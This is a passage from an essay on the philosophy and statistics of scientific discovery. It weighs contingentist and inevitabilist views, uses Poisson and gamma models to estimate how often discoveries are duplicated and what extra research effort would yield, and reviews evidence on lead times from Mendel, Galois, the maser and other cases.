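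These replies show that the challenge is unfair, but they give no reason to believe in any particular alternative. Some contingentists have therefore tried to meet the challenge with theories that scientists once took seriously. The philosopher Hasok Chang argues that chemists gave up too soon on phlogiston, the substance that burning materials supposedly released. The historian Gregory Radick has explored how biology might have developed if W. F. R. Weldon's statistical approach to inheritance had won out over Mendelian genetics. The philosopher Steven French is sceptical of this strategy because, he argues, if an abandoned theory was only a rough sketch, we can't tell what it would have become, and if scientists had worked it out in detail, they presumably had good reasons for dropping it. His second point is weaker than the first, since scientists can also drop a theory because its main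 advocate dies or students prefer to work on something else.

Inevitabilists have a similar problem. Hacking's example is the speed of light, which is about 186,000 miles per second, though Ole Rømer's work in the seventeenth century led to a figure of about 140,000. An inevitabilist can say that Rømer would have got the right answer with modern instruments and no mistakes, but this comes close to saying only that people who repeat our work will get our results.

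An inevitabilist could make the claim falsifiable by predicting that people who keep improving their measurements of the speed of light, by whatever methods they invent, will get closer and closer to the same value. For a physical constant, this prediction is very believable. It is much harder to state such a prediction for a whole theory, because improving a theory can mean making it simpler, more accurate or more useful, and these aims can lead to different theories.

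### Theories that nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford gave a more general reason to think there are alternatives we don't know about. Scientists have repeatedly been able to think of only one or a few theories that fitted their evidence well. Later scientists then thought of radically different theories that the earlier evidence supported just as well. In 1800, for example, astronomers' observations fitted Einstein's theory of gravity as well as they fitted Newton's, but nobody had conceived of Einstein's. Stanford concluded that our best current theories typically have such alternatives too.

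Scientific realists, who hold that successful theories are at least approximately true, can answer that later theories usually preserve much of what made earlier ones successful. Weinberg's example is Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism. Physicists now regard them as an approximation that holds for weak, slowly varying fields, but within those limits they have lasted for a century, and Weinberg expected them to last indefinitely. Any rival physics that described such fields equally well would have to agree with Maxwell's predictions about them.

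This answer works better for the equations than for the physical explanation that came with them. Maxwell thought light was a disturbance in an ether that filled space, and physicists later abandoned the ether but kept his equations. A separate community might therefore have found equivalent equations and explained them quite differently.

Trizio notes that Stanford used his argument to attack realism, not to defend contingentism. Einstein's theory replaced Newton's because it was better, so this example is compatible with what Trizio calls strong inevitabilism, the view that when two theories of the same subject are incompatible, one must be a more successful step than the other. On that view, every successful community might pass from something like Newton's theory to something like Einstein's. Stanford's argument is therefore stronger evidence about when scientists reach a theory than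 about which theories they reach. Scientists can go for a very long time without thinking of a theory that their evidence already supports, though AI might think of some of these theories sooner.

### Judging one field at a time

Aylward argues that neither side should start with the benefit of the doubt. People often treat inevitabilism as the default, and he examines three justifications for this. The first is that reality pulls scientists towards the truth, but scientists have abandoned many theories that were successful in their day. The second is that rational scientists could have drawn only one conclusion from their evidence, which is what contingentists dispute. The third is that some ideas were "in the air". Some historians say this of natural selection, because its emphasis on competition matched the values of the Victorian industrial classes. If so, the idea depended on Victorian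 society, which could have been different.

Kidd argues that contingentism should be the default instead because it is the humbler view. Aylward replies that it is also humble to judge each case separately. The sciences differ enormously in their subjects and methods, so someone could reasonably think that electrons were inevitable in physics but that genes were not inevitable in biology. A result can also become inevitable over time. The philosopher Ronald Giere suggests that this happens once nothing remains that could plausibly divert scientists from the result.

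Judging case by case is sensible, but Aylward goes too far in saying that we can infer little about other results from a conclusion about one. If historians found that isolated communities had reached the same results in nine branches of chemistry, we should expect the same in a tenth. The sciences are too varied for a single answer, but neighbouring fields often share instruments, methods and standards of proof, so we can learn something about one from another.

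### What multiples can show

Radick proposed that a conclusion looks more inevitable the more separate lines of research have reached it, and the more independent those lines were. In multiple discoveries, the lines of research are rarely very independent, as with Gell-Mann and Zweig. Measure for Measure's *Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024) points out that contingentists can therefore explain these discoveries as easily as inevitabilists can.

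Suppose two chemists work in the same field, and the chance that they both find a certain result is 35% if any successful chemistry would contain it, but 30% if only a chemistry like ours would. These numbers are invented, but the first is slightly higher because a result that people can reach from many starting points may also be easier to reach from ours. If we thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand, learning that both chemists found the result should raise our confidence that it was inevitable from 50% to only about 54%.

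The same multiple discovery can be much stronger evidence that the result did not depend on either chemist. Li and colleagues' conclusion that discoveries arise from historical context and not individual genius therefore doesn't settle the argument about content. A contingentist can agree and add that a different historical context would have led to different discoveries.

Famous cases of multiple discovery may involve little independence, as with the three botanists who revived Mendel's laws in 1900. According to Radick, all three had known of Mendel's work at earlier stages of their research, and the principles they established only partly resembled his conclusions. Discoverers who started with different theories and instruments would provide better evidence that a discovery was inevitable. But even scientific communities separated by war had usually learned the same science beforehand.

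Soler adds the difficulty that, even if two sciences had developed entirely separately, their scientists might change both sets of theories when they met and tried to reconcile them. The two sciences could then agree on a theory that neither would have reached alone. Kuhn thought something similar had happened with the conservation of energy, which physicists assembled from pieces that different people had found.

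## The view that chance and the number of searchers decide

Luck alone would also produce multiples, which Merton took as a sign that discoveries are virtually inevitable once science is ready for them. In *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men reaching into a tree that holds a thousand apples, each grabbing one at random. Some men will grab the same apple as someone else, and about 37% of the apples will be left on the tree.

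Price was a historian of science whom Merton and Garfield called the father of scientometrics, the quantitative study of science. The apples stand for discoveries that are ready to be made, and the men stand for researchers. Two researchers sometimes make the same discovery because many researchers are looking for a limited number of discoveries, and this can happen even if the discovery was not inevitable.

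### The Poisson model

Each man has a 0.001 chance of grabbing any particular apple. If the men choose independently, the chance that all thousand miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that exactly one man grabs it while the other 999 miss is 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹⁹⁹, which is also about 37%. The remaining 26% is the chance that two or more men grab it.

The same reasoning works for any large number of researchers, *N*, who each have a small chance, *p*, of making a particular discovery. The average number of discoverers is μ = *Np*. The chance that exactly *k* researchers make the discovery is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *N*, times *p*ᵏ, times (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. When *N* is large and *p* is small, this is very close to

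P(*k*) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / *k*!

This is the Poisson distribution. In Price's example μ is 1.

The researchers don't have to be equally good. If some have a much better chance than others, μ is the sum of their chances, and the distribution stays almost the same as long as nobody's chance is large. But the model does assume that all the discoveries are equally easy, which causes problems later.

### Neither genius nor determinism

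The psychologist Dean Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, reports testing the model in 1978 on the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. He found that it could predict almost all of the variation in how many multiples had two, three, four or more discoverers. This is easy to check for Merton's list. With 1,000 ripe discoveries and a μ of 1, the model predicts 184 with two discoverers, 61 with three, 15 with four and three with five. Merton had 179, 51, 17 and six. The model does badly only for six or more discoverers, where Merton had eleven multiples, far more than it predicts.

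Simonton concluded that scientific progress is largely indeterminate. If nearly every ripe discovery were bound to be made within the period, μ would have to be high. At μ = 5, researchers would miss fewer than 1% of ripe discoveries, but the most common number of discoverers would be four or five, and triples would outnumber doubles. In Merton's list, doubles outnumber triples by more than three to one. This suggests that μ is low, which would mean that researchers missed many ripe discoveries. Simonton called these "nulltons" and estimated that they made up over a third of all ripe discoveries.

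He thought the great-genius theory did no better, because there would be no multiples if each discovery needed one particular person. In 1979 he compared the two theories with chance, using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. He looked at the distribution of multiples, overall and within disciplines, and at whether more eminent scientists took part in more of them or were more often first. Chance fit the data best, and the *zeitgeist*, or spirit of the times, came second. He then combined elements of all three explanations in one probabilistic account.

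Simonton (2018), in *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?*, recalls a sociology professor at Harvard telling him that genius was not a proper subject for psychologists, since multiples showed that creativity came from society. Simonton thinks individuals matter a great deal, and the Poisson model leaves room for this. He illustrates how unequal creators are with a group of 155, in which 100 have one success each and one person has ten. Suppose the person with ten is a scientist and μ is 1. The chance that nobody else makes a given one of those discoveries in the same period is e^(−1), or 37%. Without this scientist, about four of the ten would go unmade in that period, and others would make the remaining six. Such a productive scientist would also have several multiples by chance, so the thirty that Kelly counts for Kelvin may show little more than that Kelvin discovered a lot.

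But "indeterminate" overstates what the model implies, because a discovery that researchers miss in one period usually stays ripe for the next. If μ is 1 per decade, the chance that a discovery remains unmade after three decades is e^(−3), or 5%, so Merton could accept the whole calculation. It is also hard to say what span of time a μ from such lists describes, because some of their discoverers worked in the same year and others centuries apart.

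### What more searchers would add

Suppose research effort rises tenfold, perhaps because of automated researchers, and no new prerequisites arrive for a while. The share of ripe discoveries that somebody makes is 1 − e^(−μ), so raising μ from 1 to 10 increases that share from 63% to nearly 100%. Ten times the effort therefore yields only 1.6 times as many distinct discoveries, and most of the extra work repeats what someone else has done.

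For a small increase in effort, the relevant number is λ, the percentage rise in distinct discoveries from a 1% rise in effort. Raising effort by 1% raises μ by 1%. The share found rises at a rate of e^(−μ) for each unit of μ, so

λ = μ e^(−μ) / (1 − e^(−μ)) = μ / (e^μ − 1).

At μ = 1, λ is 0.58. The numerator, μ e^(−μ), is the share of ripe discoveries that exactly one person makes, and the denominator is the share that at least one person makes. So λ is the share of singletons among the discoveries that people make.

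If 1% of researchers were removed at random, science would lose about 1% of singletons, the discoveries made by only one researcher. It would keep almost all the multiples, because each had another discoverer. If 58% of discoveries are singletons, science would lose about 0.58% of its discoveries, and adding 1% more researchers would gain about as much.

| μ | Ripe discoveries missed | Made once | Made more than once | λ | Gain from ten times the effort |
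|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 0.95 | 6.6 times |
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 0.77 | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 0.58 | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 0.31 | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.16 | 1.05 times |

These figures are calculated from the model, not measured in fields that gained researchers. They also depend on the added researchers being like the existing ones. Researchers with different abilities might be good at making the discoveries that the others tend to miss.

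The gain of 1.6 times measures how many discoveries are made, not how much sooner they come. If μ is 1 per decade, ten times the effort cuts the average wait from ten years to one. Researchers would find most of what was ripe in the first year or two and then have little left to do until new prerequisites arrived. The 1.6 also applies only to a fixed set of discoveries. Some prerequisites are themselves discoveries, so faster research would make new discoveries ripe sooner.

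History suggests that the set of ripe discoveries does grow. Price estimated that science had grown by about five orders of magnitude in three centuries. If the number of ripe discoveries had stayed the same, μ would have risen about 100,000-fold, and every discovery would now have many independent discoverers. Either the supply of ripe discoveries grew along with science, or researchers became much better at avoiding duplicate work. I suspect both happened. But the supply had three centuries to grow, and a sudden tenfold rise in effort would not give it that time.

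### News of a discovery

Unlike the blindfolded men, who can't see which apples are already taken, researchers can learn from journals what has already been discovered. In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed a different distribution, the contagious Poisson, in which each discovery of a result changes the chance that someone else will discover it. They argued that this contagion is negative, meaning that people stop looking for a result once they hear of it.

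Simonton replied in 1986 that the simple Poisson model is their model with contagion set to zero, and that the two give virtually the same predictions for the actual lists. Negative contagion should make the number of discoverers vary less than the simple Poisson model predicts. Simonton found that it varied slightly more in Merton's list, Ogburn and Thomas's list, and his own, which would mean that contagion was positive.

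This is a good answer to the distribution that Brannigan and Wanner chose, but it doesn't show that communication is unimportant. If some discoveries are much easier than others, the number of discoverers per discovery will vary more. Communication could reduce the variation while unequal difficulty increases it, and the result might closely resemble a simple Poisson distribution.

Simonton built six simulation models, adding features such as communication of successes and failures, exhaustion of the available discoveries, and differences in how likely each attempt was to succeed. All six produced the same distribution of multiples but very different numbers of discoveries that nobody made. Since nobody can list missed discoveries, the only way to count them is to extrapolate from the multiples. Simonton's "over a third" is therefore much less secure than the fit to Merton's list suggests.

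Communication also makes singletons an unreliable guide to λ. If news travelled instantly, every discovery would be a singleton, and the formula would imply that extra effort was never wasted. But the true λ would depend on what researchers did after hearing the news. If they stopped work, the share of ripe discoveries made would still be 1 − e^(−μ), and λ would still be 0.58 at μ = 1. If they moved on to other ripe discoveries, they would waste less effort and λ would be higher, until the ripe discoveries began to run out.

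### Easy and hard discoveries

A more serious problem for the simple model is the long tail that Li and colleagues found in several lists, including Simonton's own 1,434 multiples. The obvious explanation is that discoveries differ in how many people are likely to make them. Clancy likewise finds that independent discovery is fairly common for ideas that people know to be big and less common for other ideas.

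One way to include this is to give each ripe discovery its own expected number of discoverers, and to let these numbers follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities that can't be negative. Take a gamma distribution with a mean of 1 and a shape of 0.5, where a lower shape means more inequality. Half of all ripe discoveries then have an expected number below 0.46, while one in ten has an expected number above 2.7. Averaging the Poisson chance of being missed over all of them gives

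share missed = (1 + 2μ)^(−1/2),

where μ is now the mean across discoveries.

At μ = 1, researchers make 42% of ripe discoveries, compared with 63% when all are equally easy, because much of their effort goes into finding the easy ones again. With ten times the effort, they make 78%, or 1.85 times as many. This is a larger proportional gain than in the equal case, but more than a fifth of ripe discoveries remain unmade.

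This is a problem for Li and colleagues' argument that the long tail supports inevitability. For a given average number of discoverers, a longer tail means that more possible discoveries are made by nobody. A discovery that nine people made was surely about to happen, but we can infer little from it about the ones that nobody made.

λ still equals the share of singletons, because the argument about removing 1% of researchers never assumed that discoveries were equally easy. At μ = 1 it is 0.46, lower than the 0.58 of the simple model, but it falls much more slowly as effort grows. After a tenfold increase λ is still 0.13, whereas in the simple model it is below 0.001.

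The two models lead to very different conclusions from Merton's list, in which multiples had 2.58 discoverers on average. The simple model matches that average with a μ of 1.4, which means that researchers missed 25% of ripe discoveries and would have made 1.3 times as many with ten times the effort. The gamma model with a shape of 0.5 matches it with a μ of 0.37, which means that researchers missed 76% and would have made 2.7 times as many with ten times the effort.

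The gamma model also fits Merton's list better. The list has 51 triples and eleven cases with six or more discoverers. The gamma model predicts 60 and about five, while the simple model predicts 73 and two. Simonton suspected that historians overlook many multiples, especially those with few discoverers. If so, the true μ is lower and researchers missed even more discoveries. Some of the largest multiples may also include people who didn't really make the discovery, which would exaggerate the inequality.

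If difficulty varies this much, the discoveries that remain after a large increase in effort will be unusually hard. In the example with a mean of 1, the ripe discoveries still unmade after a tenfold effort would average 1/21 of a discoverer each at the original level of effort. Many of them would have stayed unmade for a very long time without the extra researchers.

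## How often the same discovery is made twice

Unlike Merton's and Simonton's lists, some studies start with a set of papers, patents or inventions and then look for duplicates. The share with duplicates ranges from 0.02% of patents to 38% of major inventions. Much of this range comes from differences in what researchers counted as a duplicate and how long they gave one to appear.

### Papers

In the spring of 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, and he reported the results in *Competition in Science* (1974). According to Clancy, 63% had at least once found that another scientist had published their discovery first. This had happened to 16% more than once, and to 1.2% on the project they were working on at the time. If the scientists surveyed were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten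 to publication on any one project was about 2.5%.

The estimate of 2.5% per project may be a little low. At that rate, a scientist who had finished twenty projects would have only a 40% chance of having lost out at least once, and would need about forty projects to reach 63%. Some scientists had probably also dropped a project after someone else published, so they would no longer have counted it as current.

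The best data come from structural biology, in which scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps the structure secret at first, usually for two to six months. If two teams deposit structures of the same protein before either becomes public, neither can have copied the other's deposit. The archive also releases structures that never reach a journal, so the data include projects that teams abandon after depositing a structure.

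Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 races between teams working on the same molecular structure, among 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017. In 2013, for example, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University deposited structures of the same enzyme complex a week apart. Irvine's structure came out two months before Leiden's. The Leiden team's paper was still under review, and the team added that the complex fitted together in essentially the same way in both structures.

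Just under 5% of projects were in a race, and a project had a 2.9% chance of losing one. The 2.9% is a share of all projects, including many on proteins whose structure, or a very similar one, was already public. Clancy instead treats it as the share of proteins that more than one team discovered. *Race to the Bottom*, a companion paper by Hill and Stein (2025), covers only the first structure of each protein. Between 7% and 8% of these were in a race, which is closer to the share of discoveries that two teams made.

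Scientists expect far more competition than the data show. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine they had just finished a very promising project. On average, the biologists put the chance that someone would beat them to publication at 27%, but the actual rate was 8% in the most comparable part of the data. The biologists may have been counting looser kinds of overlap too. Even so, the gap weakens Merton's argument that scientists' hurry to publish shows how replaceable their discoveries are.

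Clancy describes two other studies of papers, which are harder to interpret. Painter and colleagues (2020) tracked technical words that entered evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011. Of the 3,488 new words that later papers reused, 197 (5.6%) appeared in more than one paper in their first year. Clancy thinks 2–3% is more realistic, because some authors introduced a word in two papers of their own. A shared word is also weak evidence of a shared discovery, because different researchers can borrow the same concept and say different things about it.

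Bikard (2020) looked for pairs of papers that later authors often cite together in the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs among the 29.3 million biomedical papers in PubMed, or about 0.04%. But his method can detect a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and he can read the full text of at least three papers that cite both. It is unclear how many papers qualify. Clancy argues that if at least 1% do, the true rate must be well below 3%. But if exactly 1% did, the rate would be 10,927 pairs among 293,000 papers, or 3.7%, so the study puts only a loose limit on the true rate.

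### Patents

Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first. When two groups applied for the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same years, which gives a rate of 0.02%. That rate leaves out inventors who give up before applying, as Gray did in 1876.

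The rate is much higher in data on rejected applications. Cotropia and Schwartz (2018) followed 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Examiners cited about 14% of them when rejecting applications filed between 2008 and 2017 for lack of novelty. Many of these rejections concern only some of an application's claims, and applicants can often narrow them and still get a patent. In another set of applications, examiners rejected 56% for lack of novelty at some point, but only 32% of the whole set never became patents. So at most 57% (32/56) of the applications rejected for lack of novelty ultimately failed.

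Clancy estimates that other people reinvent at most 8% of patented inventions within a decade, or about 0.8% a year, but puts little weight on the figure. Some later applicants had read the earlier patent and were trying to adapt it, which inflates the estimate, but the estimate also leaves out inventors who found the patent when they searched the records and never applied.

### Major inventions

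Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, examined about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 listed in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. Potter found some parallel effort for 105 of them (55%). For 72 of them (38%), more than one inventor succeeded or came close.

The 55% includes people who only described an invention, if their mechanism could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld patented a kind of transistor in 1926 but almost certainly couldn't have built a working one with the materials of the time. The 55% also includes serious attempts that failed, such as Ostwald's effort to make ammonia using high pressure and metal catalysts. The 38% is more useful for estimating lead times, because Lilienfeld's patent would not have given anyone a working transistor.

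Potter tried to exclude inventors who had merely copied others. Thomas Hancock developed a process for vulcanising rubber, but apparently began only after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. Other cases are harder to judge. Werner von Siemens had access to a publication about Fyodor Pirotsky's electric tram, but nobody knows whether he took the idea from it. Where historians said that inventors had worked independently, Potter generally accepted their judgment.

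The share of inventions with parallel efforts did not clearly change between 1800 and 1970. The number of people trying to invent things must have grown enormously over that period, so the number of inventions ready to be made probably grew about as fast. Price's figures suggest something similar for science.

### Why the rates differ so much

Most of the gap between 2–3% of ordinary projects and 38% of major inventions probably exists because more people work on problems whose solutions would obviously be valuable. Hill and Stein estimated how promising each protein was from what scientists could have known before they started, such as whether it occurs in humans and how many papers had already mentioned it. Less than 6% of the least promising proteins were the subject of races, compared with more than 10% of the most promising.

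Other data also suggest that more important discoveries are duplicated more often. Clancy notes that the most popular group of similar proteins in Hill and Stein's data attracted almost 50 times as many deposits as the median group. Cotropia and Schwartz found that examiners were more likely to cite valuable patents against later applications, with value judged by renewals, lawsuits and citations. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists whose work was often cited were more likely to have been beaten to a discovery.

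10% is higher than 6% but still far below 38%. However, Hill and Stein's measure of promise explains only 18% of the variation in how often papers were cited, so it is rather poor at separating important proteins from minor ones. Potter's 190 inventions are also much more exceptional than even the most promising 5% of protein structures.

Potter also gave duplicates more time to appear. British inventors made more than 30 attempts to build a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, whereas two protein structures count as a race only if teams deposited them within months of each other. Time is probably not the main explanation, though. In several of Potter's best examples, including the light bulb, the integrated circuit and the steam turbine, the duplicate inventions came within two years of each other. If the chance of another inventor succeeding were 2.5% a year, a duplicate would appear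 within two years only about 5% of the time.

### Twenty years without a rediscovery

Clancy estimates that if a scientist abandons a project, there is a 2–3% chance each year that someone else will publish the result. At that rate, the probability that nobody else publishes it within twenty years is 54–67%. If the 2–3% is instead the chance over a two-year project, the probability rises to 74–82%. For important results, Clancy considers a rate of 10% a year, which would leave only 12% unpublished after twenty years.

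For protein structures, 2–3% a year is probably too low. Hill and Stein's 2.9% is the chance of losing a race in the time between deposit and release, which is usually less than half a year. If that time is four months, the chance of getting through a year without losing is 0.971³, or about 92%. The yearly chance of losing is then about 8%, and the chance that nobody publishes the structure in twenty years is 17%.

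This calculation may go too far in the other direction. Rival teams may start at about the same time because a new technique has made a protein easier to study. If none of them succeeds within a few years, there may be nobody left working on the protein.

Using one average rate for every idea also makes rediscovery look more likely than it is. Suppose a fifth of ideas have a 10% chance of rediscovery each year and the rest have a 0.6% chance, for an average of about 2.5%. After twenty years, people would have rediscovered 88% of the first group and 11% of the rest, or 27% of all ideas. If every idea had the average chance, they would have rediscovered 40%.

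### Ideas that did not look important

Clancy concludes that most ideas people can recognise in advance as important would be found by someone else if the first discoverer missed them, while a randomly chosen paper probably has no such backup. The ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only later, because few people are looking for them. Mendel's laws fit this description, since nobody else found them for 35 years.

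Potter doubts this is much of a risk. The list of 190 inventions includes some whose importance people recognised only later, such as electrical induction, yet the overall rate of multiples is very high. Potter admits that this is weak evidence unless someone separates the two kinds of invention and compares them, which would be difficult.

The overall rate of 38% could easily hide a large difference between inventions that people recognised as important in advance and those they didn't. If people had recognised half of them, and 60% of that half had several successful or nearly successful inventors, the rate for the other half would be only 16%. The list also leaves out inventions that nobody made, such as an unpromising idea whose only potential inventor gave up.

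Hill and Stein's protein data don't settle this either. Even the least promising proteins were in races more than half as often as the most promising ones, which suggests that biologists don't neglect unpromising targets. But biologists can choose from many known proteins whose structures nobody has solved. In 1865, nobody had a list of unsolved problems that included the ratios in which pea plants inherit their traits. Clancy's worry is more serious for discoveries like this, where someone has to think of the question first.

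The Cold War provides some evidence, because Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation. Clancy cites Borjas and Doran (2012), who quote the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis on a problem that had stumped him for twenty years. He had asked everyone in America who might have been able to help, and it turned out that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. So a question that a leading mathematician cared about could go unanswered in one country for decades after mathematicians in another had made progress on it. Clancy suggests that a better test would be to count how many of the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West had an American counterpart.

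### What ten times the effort would add

The percentage gain in discoveries from 1% more effort, λ, equals the share of discoveries that are singletons, so these rates also give estimates of λ. If 38% of discoveries are multiples, as in Potter's data, λ is about 0.62 and μ, the average number of discoverers per ripe discovery, is about 0.9. Ten times the effort would then produce 1.7 times as many inventions. If only 2.9% are multiples, λ is about 0.97, μ is about 0.06, and ten times the effort would produce almost eight times as many.

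| What counts as a multiple | Share of discoveries | μ | λ | Gain from ten times the effort | Gain if difficulty varies widely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein projects that lost a race (Hill and Stein) | 2.9% | 0.06 | 0.97 | 7.8 times | 8.0 times |
| First structures of a protein that were in a race (Hill and Stein) | 7.7% | 0.16 | 0.92 | 5.4 times | 6.0 times |
| Inventions with several successes or near-successes (Potter) | 38% | 0.89 | 0.62 | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
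| Inventions with any parallel effort (Potter) | 55% | 1.44 | 0.45 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |

The last column uses the gamma model with a shape of 0.5, which is probably more realistic because Li and colleagues found a long tail in protein structures and elsewhere. This model barely changes the gain when multiples are rare, but raises it by almost half for major inventions.

The large gains for proteins apply only over a short period. If another team has a 2.9% chance of publishing a given structure every four months, the expected number of such teams reaches 0.88 after ten years, almost the same as the μ from Potter's 38%. With a fixed set of ripe proteins, ten times the effort would yield only about 1.7 times as many structures over the decade. Most of what the extra researchers found in the first few months would be additional discoveries, but over ten years much of it would be structures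 that someone else would have solved anyway, just later.

Several biases make duplicates look rarer than they are, and so make λ look too high. Researchers usually stop looking for a result once someone publishes it. Hill and Stein also leave out near-ties, including pairs of papers that a journal published together, and teams that lost before they had deposited a structure. Where they could check the dates, 1,778 projects had lost before their teams deposited a structure, and 979 lost afterwards. Even the 1,778 includes only projects whose teams carried on and deposited a structure later.

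Older figures may also be too low for today's more crowded fields. *The survival of scientific stylization* (Shu and Pan, 2023) measured how much each of 58 million papers differed from the five most similar papers in its field that year. On its scale, the average difference fell from 0.61 in the 1960s to 0.43 in the 2010s, so Hagstrom's scientists may have had fewer close competitors in 1966 than scientists have now.

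Other biases make duplicates look more common than they are. Hill and Stein count two proteins as the same if their sequences are at least 50% similar, although their results hold when they require identical sequences. They chose structural biology partly because its questions have one right answer. Two economics papers on the minimum wage, by contrast, can use different methods and settings without either making the other redundant. Potter counts near-successes. Historians have also searched much harder for rivals to famous inventors than to obscure ones.

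The protein data probably undercount duplicates overall, while Potter's count is probably too high. The two rates would therefore be much closer than 2.9% and 38% if they covered discoveries of similar importance, followed for a similar length of time.

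## How long the world would have waited

We can't rerun history without Bell or Darwin to measure a lead time directly. Four kinds of evidence give rough estimates: the gaps between duplicate discoveries, the delay between an invention becoming possible and someone making it, the effects of cutting scientists off from one another, and the time secret discoveries took to appear in public.

### Gaps between duplicates

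In about 20% of Merton's 264 multiples, all the discoverers reached the result within a year of each other, but in 34% the discoveries spanned ten years or more. If the chance of a repeat were the same every year and for every discovery, 20% within one year would mean 89% within ten. The actual figure was 66%, so the chance evidently varied.

These gaps cover only discoveries that somebody made again, so they omit the longest waits. The gaps also tend to come from obscure work, because a scientist who has read about a result can't discover it independently ten years later. Merton likened an unnoticed discovery to a signal that is lost in noise and has to be sent again before scientists can use it.

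The best-known case is Mendel's laws, which he presented in 1865 and others rediscovered in 1900. Biologists ignored his work in between, so those 35 years roughly show what science would have been like without him. The world may have waited much longer than 35 years for these laws. In the LessWrong discussion *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, one participant argues that someone who knew basic mathematics could have done Mendel's experiments at almost any time in the last few thousand years.

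Other participants reply that Mendel made little difference, since biologists recognised his work only when they were about to find the laws anyway. Both sides can be right, because Mendel found the laws 35 years early but may have hardly brought forward their use. His lead may even have been longer than 35 years. Radick says the rediscoverers had already come across Mendel's work, and if so, it may have helped them see the pattern in their own results.

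The mathematician Évariste Galois died in 1832, and his work on what became group theory stayed unpublished until 1846. Participants in the discussion point out that other mathematicians made little direct progress towards it in those fourteen years. Without Galois, the wait would therefore have been at least fourteen years. It could have been much longer, because his work's publication makes it impossible to know when others would have reached the same ideas on their own.

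### Inventions that could have come sooner

Potter followed the count of multiple inventions with a 2026 study of how long inventions had been possible before anyone made them. Potter used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate how early each invention could have come, and got dates for 166 inventions. People made 64% of them within 50 years on one definition of when an invention became possible, and 90% on another. Thirty inventions waited more than a century. That count must use the first definition, because only about 17 inventions waited even 50 years on the second.

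If inventors had the same chance of making each possible invention every year, a 64% chance within 50 years would mean a 2% chance each year, and a 90% chance would mean 4.5%. The average waits would be about 49 and 22 years. At 2% a year, about 22 of the 166 inventions should have taken more than a century. Thirty did, which suggests that some inventions were much less likely to occur to people than others.

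Reading these delays as lead times would be a mistake. With yearly chances this low, rivals would seldom succeed within two years of each other, but they did in several of the best examples from Potter's earlier study. So the chance of an invention must often have been low for decades and then risen sharply.

The maser, the forerunner of the laser, is a good example. It amplifies microwaves by stimulated emission, in which radiation causes an energetic molecule to release more radiation of the same kind. Albert Einstein described this in 1917. The maser also needs a resonant cavity, which feeds the radiation back through the molecules so it builds up. Engineers understood feedback and resonance from building radio transmitters, but few studied quantum physics, and few physicists built oscillators. During the Second World War, radar work brought physicists into microwave engineering. Charles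 Townes and colleagues at Columbia University had a working maser in 1954, and Nikolay Basov and Aleksandr Prokhorov in Moscow published their own theory of the device that year.

The maser came 37 years after Einstein's paper, but without Townes it might have taken only another year or two. Part of the delay was spent waiting for good microwave equipment, which also came from radar. The rest was because no one person yet knew both of the things needed, though both were already in print.

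Potter's delays became shorter after 1900. One explanation is that there were more inventors, who took up new possibilities faster. Another is that later inventions more often depended on recent science. Nobody could have been a century late in building a nuclear reactor, for example, because physicists discovered fission only in 1938. If inventors had just become faster, parallel efforts should have become more common, but they didn't clearly do so in Potter's earlier data. That favours the second explanation, though news of inventions also travelled faster, which would have stopped some parallel efforts.

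Several of the slowest inventions were medical. Physicians had listened to bodies for millennia before René Laennec invented the stethoscope in 1816, and his idea came from outside medicine. According to the LessWrong discussion, he got it from children playing with sticks and from his embarrassment about putting his ear to a woman's chest, and he had some experience making flutes. Half a century earlier, Leopold Auenbrugger had also borrowed an idea from outside medicine. He began tapping patients' chests to detect fluid after seeing how people in his father's wine business tapped barrels.

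Even here, it is hard to say when the invention became ripe. A stethoscope is of limited use to a physician who doesn't know which sounds go with which diseases. Laennec worked in a Paris hospital, where he could compare what he heard in a patient's chest with what he later found at autopsy. A Roman physician would have heard the same sounds through a wooden tube but learned much less from them.

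The main weakness of any such list of dates is that a language model can know how an invention worked but easily overlook a material, a manufacturing tolerance or a piece of background knowledge that its inventors needed. The model's answers may also repeat the stories that historians like to tell about neglected ideas. These errors would mostly make the delays look too long. On the other hand, the list contains only inventions that somebody eventually made, so it leaves out anything that people could have invented in 1850 and still haven't. The choice of definition also changes the number of inventions that waited more than 50 years from about 60 to about 17.

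### Communities cut off from one another

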